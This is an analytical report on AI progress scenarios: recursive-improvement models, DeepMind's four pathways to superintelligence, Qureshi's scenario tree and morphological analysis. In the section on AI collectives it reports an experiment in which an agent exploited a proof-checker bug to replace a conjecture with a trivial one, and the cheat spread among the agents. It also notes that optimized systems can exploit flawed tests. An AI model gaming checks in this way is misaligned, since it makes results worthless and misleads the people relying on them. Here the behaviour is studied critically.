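| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.87 | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 20.2 years |

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the doubling time of A shrinks fast enough that A would become infinite in under eight years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for this kind of result. A real process would run out of chips, energy or useful ideas first. With the values swapped, progress slows from the start, but software efficiency still doubles ten times in about twenty years, which multiplies it by about a thousand. Showing that λ/β is below 1 therefore rules out sustained acceleration in this model, but not large efficiency gains.

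Even if all AI research were automated, progress in the model would accelerate only if the additional research effort outweighed the growing difficulty of research. This makes an intelligence explosion less certain than the mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965, when he wrote that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines, and that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

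### Evidence on the research loop

Cunningham and colleagues drop the table's assumption that research effort doubles whenever software does. In their version, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: λ/β, the increase in research effort that comes from more capable AI, and the increase in capability that comes from better software.

They put λ/β at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have the number of researchers and the compute for experiments. They put the effect of software on capability at 6.5 on the Epoch index scale. The loop would then sustain itself if each additional point on the index made AI research about 15% more productive.

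The actual figure is based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Studies had found no clear gain in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so the fourfold gain is spread over the 16 points between that model and Claude Opus 4.8, which is about 9% a point. The product of the three quantities is then about 0.56, a little over half of what acceleration would need. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain in the engineers' productivity.

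This is the most direct estimate of the loop's strength, but it could easily be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, surveyed technical workers and got estimates between 1.4 and 2. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point. But Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that number would make λ/β about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is correct.

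The 9% is also an average over a period in which the effect was probably growing. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and they list several signs that AI is contributing more to research. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months.

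These figures all come from companies that sell the models, and none measures discoveries. An engineer can merge eight times as much code without finding eight times as many improvements. OpenAI could have used the compute for something else, so its figure shows how much the company values AI in research, but not what results it got.

The loop could also weaken as AI takes over more of the work. In 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final training runs, and most of the rest went to experiments. If automated researchers also need large experiments, a million of them would have to share the same chips. How much this slowed them would depend heavily on whether they could compensate by choosing better experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far research labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive.

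AI may also help with some parts of development and not others. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute. If automated researchers cut one of them to a hundredth of its compute, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. That almost doubles efficiency, but further work on the same process can save at most another half unit. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this sort. They also think acceleration is more likely in tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics, than across all economically important abilities. AGI must be able to do most cognitive work, so a loop confined to programming might run for years without producing it.

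Another problem is checking the results, because automated researchers need tests that show whether a new system is better. Genewein and colleagues note that AI is already outgrowing benchmarks faster and faster. If a test has a flaw, a system optimized to raise its score may exploit the flaw instead of improving.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, combines these influences into a single number, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. He multiplies the potential gain in research productivity from better AI by the fraction of that gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, then divides by the rate at which research gets harder. If the result is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. For example, if the potential gain is three times the rate at which research gets harder and half of the gain survives, the result is 1.5.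 If slow human review cuts the surviving fraction to 30%, the result falls to 0.9 and the gains fade.

In Burtsev's model, hiring more people or buying more compute speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. Capabilities can therefore rise fast without self-amplification, which can also begin before anyone sees faster progress. Even with unlimited research capacity, an advantage can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each generation. If that number is 1.5 and a generation takes six months, the advantage can grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

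Burtsev also shows that companies can amplify each other's progress. Suppose the reproduction number is 0.7 within each of two identical companies, and what each learns from the other adds 0.4. The combined number is 1.1, so the pair is self-amplifying although neither company is by itself. An inspector who looked at only one company would miss this. Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations, and nobody has yet measured the reproduction number of a real laboratory.

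### New methods

A researcher may find a technique that gives AI an ability it lacked, or that achieves the same result with far less compute. Developers test it on larger models. If it still works, they adopt it, and progress resumes or jumps. In two of Qureshi's seven scenarios, a new approach like this leads to transformative AI without relying much on scaling or on AI systems doing the research.

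Genewein and colleagues distinguish additions to current methods from paradigm shifts that replace them. Continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience without losing earlier skills, could be an addition. A current model's weights stay fixed after training. It can consult notes from earlier work, but practice doesn't change it the way it changes a new employee. A paradigm shift might mean a different architecture or computers that work more like brains.

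Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods alone will not reach AGI, and they expect some additions to be necessary. In the Cybernews survey described earlier, only about half of the researchers thought a fundamental breakthrough was needed. The two claims are compatible, because someone who expects continual learning to grow out of existing techniques might not call it a breakthrough. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said in May 2026 that AGI could arrive within four years, which reflected growing confidence in the industry's technical approach. His forecast also fits his own researchers' view if the missing parts are additions to current methods.

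New methods are hard to plan for because no one can buy a known quantity of them. Most past gains in algorithmic efficiency came from many small changes rather than breakthroughs like the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Ideas also tend to get harder to find as a field matures. For example, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could get 18 times as many automated researchers in little more than a year if effective compute kept growing tenfold annually. This would help most with ideas that take few resources to test, since the resources needed for thinking fall faster than those needed for experiments.

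There may also be a limit to what AI can learn from human writing. Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote *From AGI to ASI*, argues that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained only on science from before Newton, and think it very unlikely that it would arrive at general relativity. Nobody has run this experiment, so their view is an intuition rather than evidence. They also cite recent proofs by AI systems, including work by OpenAI on the equations of fluid flow, but a new proof can use existing concepts, so these results don't show whether AI can form fundamentally new ones. AGI might not need that ability, since most cognitive work uses concepts that people already have.

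### Collectives of AI systems

Many AI systems working together might do what none could do alone. They could divide a problem into parts, specialise, check each other's answers and combine the results, as people do in a research institute. They can also exchange information much faster than people. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive might be able to talk to every employee, which would remove the need for layers of management.

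If such a group could do most cognitive work at human level, it would count as AGI even if no single member could. This works only if the members have different weaknesses. A thousand copies of a model that can't judge which experiment is worth running will probably all make the same poor choices. Genewein and colleagues regard it as an open question how much near-identical language models can gain from cooperation. They note that today's collectives often gain efficiency by working in parallel rather than through real specialisation.

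Larger groups also spend more effort on coordination, and mistakes can spread through them. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became difficult, one agent found that a bug in the proof checker let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheating. AI agents can evidently share discoveries without being told to, which a productive collective would need, but this discovery made the group's results worthless.

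### Google DeepMind's four pathways

Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* in June 2026 and has since revised it. Its four pathways are scaling, new methods, collectives and recursive improvement. These resemble the mechanisms above, but Genewein and colleagues take AGI as given and ask how it could lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI), which they define as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

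The starting point changes what each pathway has to achieve.

| Pathway | On the way to AGI | From AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | More compute has to supply abilities that current systems lack | Running millions of fast copies of a human-level system might be enough |
| New methods | They may have to supply a missing ability, such as continual learning | They may raise the limits of systems that already match people |
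| Collectives | The members have gaps that others must fill | Each member can already do most cognitive work |
| Recursive improvement | AI first has to become good enough to do AI research | AGI could probably do AI research from the start |

All four mechanisms look easier when starting from AGI, so the report's arguments for rapid progress after AGI do not show that AGI is close. Someone building scenarios for the arrival of AGI can use the same headings but needs new evidence.

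Genewein and colleagues have no separate pathway for indirect recursive improvement. Instead, they include money and politics among seven possible bottlenecks and pair each bottleneck with something that could counter it. For example, the cost of scaling might grow too fast, but income from AI could help pay for it. This pairing is useful in any list of mechanisms because it lets a planner compare what might stop progress with what might keep it going. They leave the strength of each bottleneck as an open research question.

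### Testing the list

A good entry on the list is causal, separable from the others and observable. A causal entry describes a process that raises capabilities. "Benchmark scores keep rising" doesn't qualify, because it describes a result that any of the mechanisms could produce. "Rivalry between America and China" qualifies only if the entry includes the steps that link rivalry to capabilities, such as governments paying for data centres that train better models.

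Entries are separable if one can operate without another and no source of progress appears twice. Effective compute overlaps with recursive improvement because it includes algorithmic efficiency, which automated researchers would also improve. A list with both compute scaling and direct recursive improvement should therefore count only physical compute under scaling. Genewein and colleagues' list has a similar overlap, since it treats cooperation between AI systems both as a separate pathway and as a form of recursive improvement.

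Some mechanisms may be impossible to separate completely. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large models than for small ones. In their extreme example, capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it to 1,000 adds nothing more. In that case, automated research could not sustain progress for long after compute stopped growing, so a scenario in which it takes over from scaling would fail. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because developers kept building larger models, and they might look for different algorithms if compute stopped growing.

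Listing an observable for a mechanism gives outsiders something to measure. They can see data centres and much of the money that pays for them. Direct recursive improvement is harder to see because only a few companies have the relevant figures. Cunningham and colleagues want those companies to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be subjective but would give a first indication of whether compute for experiments is the bottleneck.

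"A new method" is the hardest mechanism to observe, because the phrase could refer to anything and people may recognise the method only afterwards. It is more useful if the author names the ability that current systems lack. For example, if that ability is learning on the job, an evaluator can check whether a system does a job better after a month than on the first day, and still remembers how to do everything else.

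## Combining mechanisms into a small scenario tree

After listing the mechanisms, a planner has to work out how they might combine. Qureshi does this in the third chapter of her report for Convergence Analysis. She uses four parameters, three with two values and one with three, which would give 24 combinations. Many of these make no sense, such as strong recursive improvement that never begins, so she arranges the parameters as a tree of questions in which each answer determines the next question. The tree leads to five scenarios, and she adds two more that don't come from it.

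### The questions

All four questions concern the ten years to 2035:

1. Does compute scaling continue as before, or does it meet a serious bottleneck?
2. If it meets one, do indirect feedback loops become strong enough to overcome it?
3. Does a period of direct recursive improvement begin?
4. If it does, does it accelerate progress, only sustain the current rate as bottlenecks grow, or fail to do even that?

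Qureshi's bottleneck can be anything that seriously slows scaling. Besides the shortages of data, power and money described earlier, she considers less familiar candidates. Developers might have to try many training environments before they find one that rewards the abilities they want. Some abilities might develop only in a system with a physical or simulated body. Or the world might have enough chips to train a transformative system, but no single company could get enough of them.

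She doesn't include a question about how far away TAI is when recursive improvement begins, although she raises this in her chapter on recursive improvement, along with the improvement's speed, duration and starting time. The distance reappears in her scenario descriptions.

### Five scenarios from the tree

In the Straight Path scenario, compute scaling meets no serious bottleneck and direct recursive improvement never begins. Developers quickly fix any problems with data or algorithms, for example by training on model-generated data, and more compute is then enough to produce TAI by 2035. If larger training runs stopped helping but longer reasoning at run time still helped, Qureshi would count that as a variant of the same scenario, unless the cause was a chip shortage, which would limit both.

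If scaling continues and direct recursive improvement also begins, the result is the Dual Engine scenario, in which automated researchers improve the models while developers keep adding compute, and progress accelerates.

The other three scenarios start with a serious bottleneck. In Rising Tide, indirect loops overcome it. For example, progress stalls because developers can no longer afford enough compute, then resumes once their existing systems attract enough investment to pay for more.

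If the indirect loops are too weak to do this, progress depends on AI systems taking over AI research. In New Spark, direct recursive improvement begins soon and is just strong enough to keep capabilities rising at the current rate, so TAI arrives by 2035 only if AI was already fairly close to it. In New Engine, the improvement is strong enough to accelerate progress. Qureshi holds that in this scenario, as in Dual Engine, TAI arrives by 2035 even if it was far away when the process began.

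A rough calculation shows how much this claim depends on the acceleration. It measures the distance to TAI in years of progress at the 2025 rate. It assumes that any serious bottleneck stops progress completely at the start of 2028, and that progress resumes at the start of 2030 in Rising Tide, New Spark and New Engine. It also assumes that direct recursive improvement triples the rate from 2030 in New Engine and Dual Engine.

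| Scenario | Calculation | Progress by 2035, in years at the 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | 10 years at the normal rate | 10 |
| Rising Tide | 3 years, a two-year stall, then 5 years | 8 |
| New Spark | 3 years, a two-year stall, then 5 years | 8 |
| New Engine | 3 years, a two-year stall, then 5 years at triple the rate | 18 |
| Dual Engine | 5 years, then 5 years at triple the rate | 20 |

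If TAI is seven years of progress away, it arrives by 2035 in all five scenarios. At a distance of 15 years, it arrives by then only in New Engine and Dual Engine, and at 25 years it doesn't arrive by then in any of them. Distance therefore matters in every scenario, and a one-time increase in the rate of progress can offset only part of it.

Progress that keeps accelerating could cover a greater distance than a one-time speedup, but Qureshi puts both in New Engine. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* separates them. It argues that soon after AI systems can do all AI research, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, which would make progress much faster than today. It then considers whether progress would keep accelerating. A planner who expects TAI to be far away should split New Engine the same way.

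### Two scenarios that rest on a new approach

After completing the tree, Qureshi checks for important omissions and adds two scenarios. In one, LLM Hybrid, researchers combine a large language model (LLM) with symbolic reasoning, which manipulates explicit statements by rules, or with new learning methods. The hybrid is much more general than current systems, and fairly small or quick improvements turn it into TAI.

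In Intelligent Network, developers connect many narrow systems that together can do enough to transform society. Qureshi compares this to Comprehensive AI Services, Eric Drexler's idea that many specialised AI services could together do what people usually expect of one general system.

| Scenario | Mechanisms at work | Bottleneck | What must be true for TAI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | Compute scaling | None that is serious | Enough compute for TAI is within ten years' reach, and small problems have quick fixes |
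| Rising Tide | Compute scaling and indirect loops | Serious, but the loops overcome it | The loops gain strength early enough to make up for the stall |
| New Spark | Moderate direct recursive improvement | Serious, and indirect loops don't overcome it | AI research becomes automated soon, and TAI is already near |
| New Engine | Strong direct recursive improvement | Serious, and indirect loops don't overcome it | Automated research accelerates progress enough to cover the remaining distance |
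| Dual Engine | Compute scaling and direct recursive improvement | None that is serious | The combined acceleration is enough to cover the remaining distance |
| LLM Hybrid | A new architecture or learning method | The limits of current language models | Someone finds the method early, and it needs little further work |
| Intelligent Network | Many narrow systems working together | The narrowness of each system | The combination can do what no member can |

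### Overlapping branches

Formally, every possible future fits only one scenario in the tree. Once indirect loops have overcome the bottleneck, the future counts as Rising Tide, whatever happens later. But Qureshi says that direct recursive improvement may also begin in Rising Tide. The scenario therefore covers both a future in which people do the research and growing revenue pays for compute, and one in which AI systems take over the research after the bottleneck has gone. The latter looks more like Dual Engine with an interruption. An official who wants to know where to look for rapid progress would need to separate the two.

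New Spark and New Engine both require indirect loops to be too weak to overcome the bottleneck, yet Qureshi also expects direct recursive improvement to level off without those loops. The two claims are compatible only if the loops are strong enough to support automated research but too weak to restart scaling. This could happen if the bottleneck was data, since a company might have plenty of money and chips but nothing useful to train on. If the bottleneck was money or chips, automated researchers would also lack them, and New Engine would be much harder to sustain.

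A shortage of data could also stop more than one mechanism. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, describes the optimists' view that automated researchers could produce training data and learning environments for the next generation within months. It contrasts this with critics' view that such accounts play down serious obstacles. If the critics are right, the data shortage that stalls scaling may also weaken the research loop meant to replace it. The answer to the scaling question then changes the likely answer to the recursive improvement question. It would help to record what the bottleneck is before asking what could overcome it.

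Reviewers could also disagree about whether a bottleneck is serious. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and releasing a product. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. That trend would produce a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to about 2035. Compute would still have grown more than sixtyfold by then, so one reviewer could conclude that scaling had continued as before and another that it had hit a serious bottleneck.

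The start of direct recursive improvement is just as hard to identify. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a gradual change in the company's work. Staff at first wrote all their own code and documents, then from 2023 used chatbots for parts of the job, such as short pieces of code. Qureshi doesn't count AI that only generates training data, though she accepts that it could produce a weaker version of the loop. Genewein and colleagues think this weaker version is plausibly already under way. Qureshi could resolve many of these borderline cases by setting thresholds, as the Centre for Future Generations did for automated research.

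### Missing routes

The tree should also cover every plausible route to TAI by 2035, but it has no scenario in which scaling continues and direct recursive improvement begins but adds little. In Straight Path the improvement never begins, and in Dual Engine it accelerates progress. This gap does little harm to Qureshi's case, because scaling could still produce TAI much as it does in Straight Path. It matters more to someone using the tree to follow events. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI helps with research but not enough for the loop to sustain itself, which fits the missing combination better than any of the named scenarios.

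A reviewer can check the seven scenarios against the four pathways in the Google DeepMind report. Scaling and recursive improvement are in the tree, new methods correspond to LLM Hybrid, and collectives correspond to Intelligent Network. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) describes the literature as converging on the same four pathways. This agreement is not fully independent, because *Grounded Scaling* cites the DeepMind report for the list and, like Qureshi, cites Drexler on collectives. The DeepMind report and *Grounded Scaling* also both start from AGI, so they might miss a route that matters only before AGI.

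None of the seven scenarios covers a single new system that replaces language models. LLM Hybrid comes closest, but it adds to current methods. Some researchers are working towards a replacement. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that China spends significant resources on other pathways to general AI alongside its large effort on language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes similar work by researchers who doubt that scaling alone can produce superintelligence, but notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. An eighth scenario could cover a replacement, which would probably take longer than LLM Hybrid because developers could reuse less of what they have.

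Two analysts could also assign the same system to different routes. *Grounded Scaling* lists search at run time as part of a paradigm shift, whereas Qureshi treats the scaling of run-time compute as a variant of Straight Path.

TAI might also arrive without any further rise in capabilities. Genewein and colleagues argue that if costs keep falling, the cognitive work that today's AI can do will become a cheap commodity. They call this cognitive industrialization and compare it to the mechanical kind, with effects on jobs, education and politics. They say it could happen even if the strongest models stopped improving. If the effects were as large as those of the industrial revolution, a future classed as a plateau in the tree would contain TAI, though not AGI. This route is more doubtful than the others, because tasks that still need people could limit the gains. Genewein and colleagues also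 expect that some uses, such as defending computers against attackers with equally good AI, would still require the strongest models. Still, people who look for scenarios by tracking rising capabilities will tend to miss this one.

### Branches that do not reach TAI by 2035

Qureshi named only the branches on which TAI arrives by 2035, but her own parameters allow others. She includes recursive improvement that is not strong enough to overcome the bottlenecks as a possible answer, but no scenario uses it. With every branch filled in, the tree looks like this:

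- Compute scaling continues
  - Direct recursive improvement does not begin: Straight Path
  - It begins but adds little: no named scenario
  - It begins and accelerates progress: Dual Engine
- Compute scaling meets a serious bottleneck
  - Indirect loops overcome it: Rising Tide
  - Indirect loops do not overcome it
    - Direct recursive improvement does not begin: plateau
    - It begins but is too weak: slow progress
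    - It sustains the current rate: New Spark
    - It accelerates progress: New Engine

The branches marked "plateau" and "slow progress" don't reach TAI by 2035 unless AI gets there before the bottleneck takes hold or someone finds a new approach in time. TAI could also arrive after 2035 in each of the five named scenarios. In the calculation above, if TAI was 12 years of progress away, uninterrupted scaling would not produce it until 2037. A reader who saw no TAI in 2035 would therefore have to check whether capabilities were still rising before concluding that scaling had failed.

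Late arrival and no arrival also require different plans. Slow progress gives a government more time to prepare for AGI, but if AI stays on a plateau, the government may have prepared for something that never arrives, and should have paid more attention to existing systems.

Other scenario sets do include slower futures. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, describes four scenarios, each with variations: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios by whether progress has slowed, continued or taken off. In its Slow Burn scenario, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. The scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* range from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment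 dry up, to an intelligence explosion.

The OECD and UK government organise their scenarios mainly by how fast AI progresses, whereas Qureshi organises hers by what drives that progress. Adding slow-progress branches to her tree would combine the two approaches. For example, a planner could trace a stall to a data shortage that automated researchers failed to solve, and would then know which development could end the stall.

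Anyone estimating the chance of TAI by 2035 also has to give some probability to the branches in which it arrives later or never. If they divided 100% among Qureshi's seven scenarios, they would only be estimating how likely each route is if TAI arrives by 2035.

### What the tree holds fixed

A tree covers only the uncertainties that its author turned into questions. Qureshi doesn't include a question about whether governments or companies will deliberately slow AI down. She lists government restrictions on compute among the possible limits on scaling, so a reader could place a slowdown on the branch for serious bottlenecks. But the next questions on that branch would be whether indirect loops or automated research could overcome the slowdown, as if it were a shortage of data. A government that restricted compute because it feared advanced AI would probably restrict automated research as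 well. It might also weaken the political loop by persuading other governments to do the same.

The first question should therefore be whether governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, and if so, whether their limits apply only to compute or to AI research too. A limit on compute alone could still lead to New Spark or New Engine. If governments also enforced limits on research, LLM Hybrid and Intelligent Network might be the only routes left, and both would be slower if researchers needed permission for large experiments.

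Some authors deal with this by saying what they exclude. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow scenario as the slowest its author can argue for, leaving aside a deliberate pause and catastrophes such as war, so readers know that progress could be slower still. Others make the slowdown their main subject. According to a podcast description from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo and his co-authors set out a policy pathway for delaying superintelligence in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

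The tree also assumes that wider conditions won't change. But a war could cut off the supply of chips, and a serious accident could change what the public will accept. A small tree can't include a question about every such event, since each new yes-or-no question can double the number of branches. Readers still need to know which events would make the whole tree out of date, and one sentence is enough to list them.

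### What Qureshi concludes from the number of routes

Qureshi favours none of the seven scenarios and accepts that some may seem less plausible than others. She concludes that having so many routes should strengthen people's belief in short timelines. If progress slows on one route, she argues, another mechanism may start to work soon enough to produce TAI by 2035. The routes also rest on different assumptions, so someone who doubts that compute scaling will last can still expect a short timeline because of automated research.

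She also thinks the route AI takes matters, partly because it could affect how far AI will have advanced beyond TAI by 2035. In the earlier calculation, if TAI was seven years of progress away in 2025, AI would be only one year of progress beyond it by 2035 in New Spark, but 11 years beyond it in New Engine.

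## Building larger sets from many uncertain factors

Qureshi's tree has only four questions. A planner who adds more uncertainties soon has too many combinations to consider, because each new parameter multiplies the total by its number of values. Without the tree, Qureshi's parameters would give 24 combinations, and one more parameter with three values would make that 72.

### From one parameter to several

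Korinek's three economic scenarios vary only the date of AGI, and an economist can work through all three in full. Korinek (2023) argues that policymakers should plan for several futures rather than one because prominent experts disagree so sharply about AI. He later presented the same three cases in slides, JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), and gave each more than a 10% chance.

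Katzke, in his work for Convergence Analysis, combines two parameters into a grid of nine scenarios. He crosses Korinek's three dates with three views, taken from Anthropic, of how hard it is to make AI safe (optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic). The grid fits on a page, and a reader can check that every pair of values has a cell. But neither parameter is a mechanism, so the grid doesn't describe how AGI would come about.

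In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota combine five paths for AI capabilities, from a stall to exponential growth, with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. That gives 30 combinations, from which they chose five that highlight neglected security risks. Their report follows a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa with about 30 security officials, researchers and industry representatives.

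They left out the path on which AI reaches AGI by 2030 and kept the one on which it reaches superintelligence. They expect superintelligence to follow AGI almost at once, because developers would only have to run many fast copies of the AGI. That assumption is disputed, and relying on it removes a row that readers studying paths to AGI need, though they can see why it is missing and put it back.

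Hua and Belfield, whose work Katzke also discusses, asked whether European competition law would remain enforceable as AI develops. Their parameters include the inputs that matter most, the speed of development, the capability of the systems and the number of developers, each with three possible values. A fifth parameter has six values and covers whether developers are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate. These five parameters give 486 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6).

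Hua and Belfield assessed the law against each parameter separately rather than in all 486 combinations. This leaves only 18 values to consider but misses combined effects. For example, regulators might cope with rapid progress if many companies were competing, but not if one company was far ahead. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also analyses risks separately, though it acknowledges that real risks interact. For instance, an AI race might lead an authoritarian regime to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on another country's autonomous weapons, which would combine several of the risks the paper lists.

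The choice of parameters matters as much as their number. *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022), Hua and Belfield's Verfassungsblog post on the same question, also lists a sixth variable, the technical architecture of AI systems. If this variable had three values, the total would rise to 1,458. Omitting it keeps the set smaller, but the set then can't represent a change in how developers build AI.

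Katzke thinks people can reason directly through the combinations of at most about four to six parameters. With more parameters, they need a method for discarding most of the combinations.

### Morphological analysis

General morphological analysis is such a method. It has four steps:

1. List the parameters and the possible values of each.
2. Take every pair of values from different parameters and judge whether both could hold in the same future.
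3. Strike every combination that contains an impossible pair.
4. Group the remaining combinations into a few scenarios.

The second step saves most of the work because there are far fewer pairs than combinations. Ten parameters with three values and four with four values give 15,116,544 combinations but only 981 pairs. One person spending a minute on each could judge all the pairs in about 16 hours, but would need almost 29 years without a break to judge all the combinations.

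Striking one impossible pair also removes many combinations. If the two parameters have three values each, it removes one ninth of the total, or about 1.7 million in this example, and a mistaken strike removes just as many. Checking pairs also misses conflicts that appear only when three or more values are combined, just as any two of three friends can travel in a two-seat car but all three can't.

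A small case shows how the steps work. Suppose a planner chooses three parameters:

- Compute growth: continues, slows or stops.
- AI's part in AI research: a tool, most tasks or a full loop, in which AI systems do all the research and build their own successors.
- New method: none or found.

These give 18 combinations and 21 pairs. The planner judges only one pair impossible, "compute stops" with "full loop", because automated researchers need chips to run and to test their ideas. That pair appears in two combinations, one with a new method and one without, so 16 remain. She then groups them by what mainly drives progress.

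| Group | Combinations it contains | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Compute growth continues, with no full loop and no new method | 2 |
| New method | Someone finds a new method, with no full loop and any rate of compute growth | 6 |
| Automated research | A full loop, with compute growth continuing or slowing, and with or without a new method | 4 |
| Slowdown | Compute growth slows or stops, with no full loop and no new method | 4 |

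Some researchers would disagree with striking out this pair. They think a loop could run on better software alone, because existing chips keep working after their number stops growing, and better algorithms let the same chips do more research. The Centre for Future Generations expects chip shortages to make automated AI research less likely, which gives the planner some support. That isn't enough to strike out the pair, because only impossible pairs should be struck out.

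The order of events matters too, because the loop may never start if compute stops growing before AI can do research, but may already be running if compute stops later. The planner could split "stops" into "stops before AI can do most research tasks" and "stops after", which would give 24 combinations. Striking only the pair with the earlier stop would leave 22.

The decision matters in practice because an official using the original 16 combinations could conclude that a halt in the supply of chips would rule out a full loop. She would also miss the versions of Qureshi's New Spark and New Engine in which automated research takes over after compute stops growing.

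### A survey in place of pair judgements

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applies morphological analysis to 14 parameters. Some concern mechanisms, such as whether advanced AI will come from current machine learning, an entirely new approach or a hybrid. Others cover the region that develops it first, competition between countries, and governance. The paper refers to 47 values, but its table lists 46, and those 46 give its total of 15,116,544 combinations.

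Analysts usually gather a small group to judge the pairs. Kilian and colleagues instead asked people to rate each value separately for its likelihood and for its impact on society and security. They received 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge. Participants came from AI companies, universities, research groups and online forums, and their knowledge ranged from basic to expert. The average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, included these:

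| Value | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid approach to building AI | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Arms race between countries | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| AI systems that seek influence | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Rapid gains from existing compute | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Fast takeoff | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 0.43 | 0.34 |

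These ratings are not probabilities, since the likelihoods of the three periods add up to 1.51 even though advanced AI can first arrive in only one of them. Participants found it slightly more likely than not that a new algorithm or insight would get far more out of existing chips, which the survey calls a compute overhang. This is relevant to the small case above because, although an overhang is not itself a full loop, it would make one easier to run on a fixed stock of chips.

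Kilian and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each pair. AGI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, so the pair scored 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both could not exceed 0.51, and would be about 0.28 if the two were independent. Analysts also can't tell from the average whether the two values fit together, which is what they need to know about a pair.

After removing redundant and inconsistent pairs, they had 1,120. The 46 listed values can form only 1,035 pairs, even including those within one parameter, so the total must contain repeats or values missing from the list. They grouped the pairs with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data into as many groups as the analyst requests. They requested four and wrote a scenario for each:

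- **Balancing Act:** countries turn inward, AI remains limited and advanced AI takes more than 40 years.
- **Accelerating Change:** a few large companies dominate, and technology advances faster than institutions can adapt.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** general abilities emerge from many systems that communicate with each other.
- **Emergence:** an arms race leads to a sudden rise in capabilities within 20 years, outside the West.

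The algorithm grouped pairs with similar scores, whether or not one value would help cause the other, so some of the combinations are odd. In Accelerating Change, for example, governance and safety standards improve despite rivalry between blocs of countries. Kilian and colleagues see such combinations as a way to find scenarios that others overlook. That may be so, but a reader who wants to know how AGI could come about still needs a reason for the values to occur together.

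Kilian acknowledged in online comments that the survey was rather ambiguous. He also noted that morphological analysis does not usually rely on surveys of this kind.

### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis between August 2024 and April 2025, with its own staff making the judgements. They started with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer. They removed factors that mainly cause or result from others. For example, they dropped chip shortages and a lack of training data because both affect automated AI research, and job losses because these depend on what AI can do.

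The shorter list has less overlap but also fewer mechanisms. Automated AI research is the only one of the nine parameters that drives further progress in AI. Most of the others concern safety, competition or governance, so the list describes the world around advanced AI better than how it would arise.

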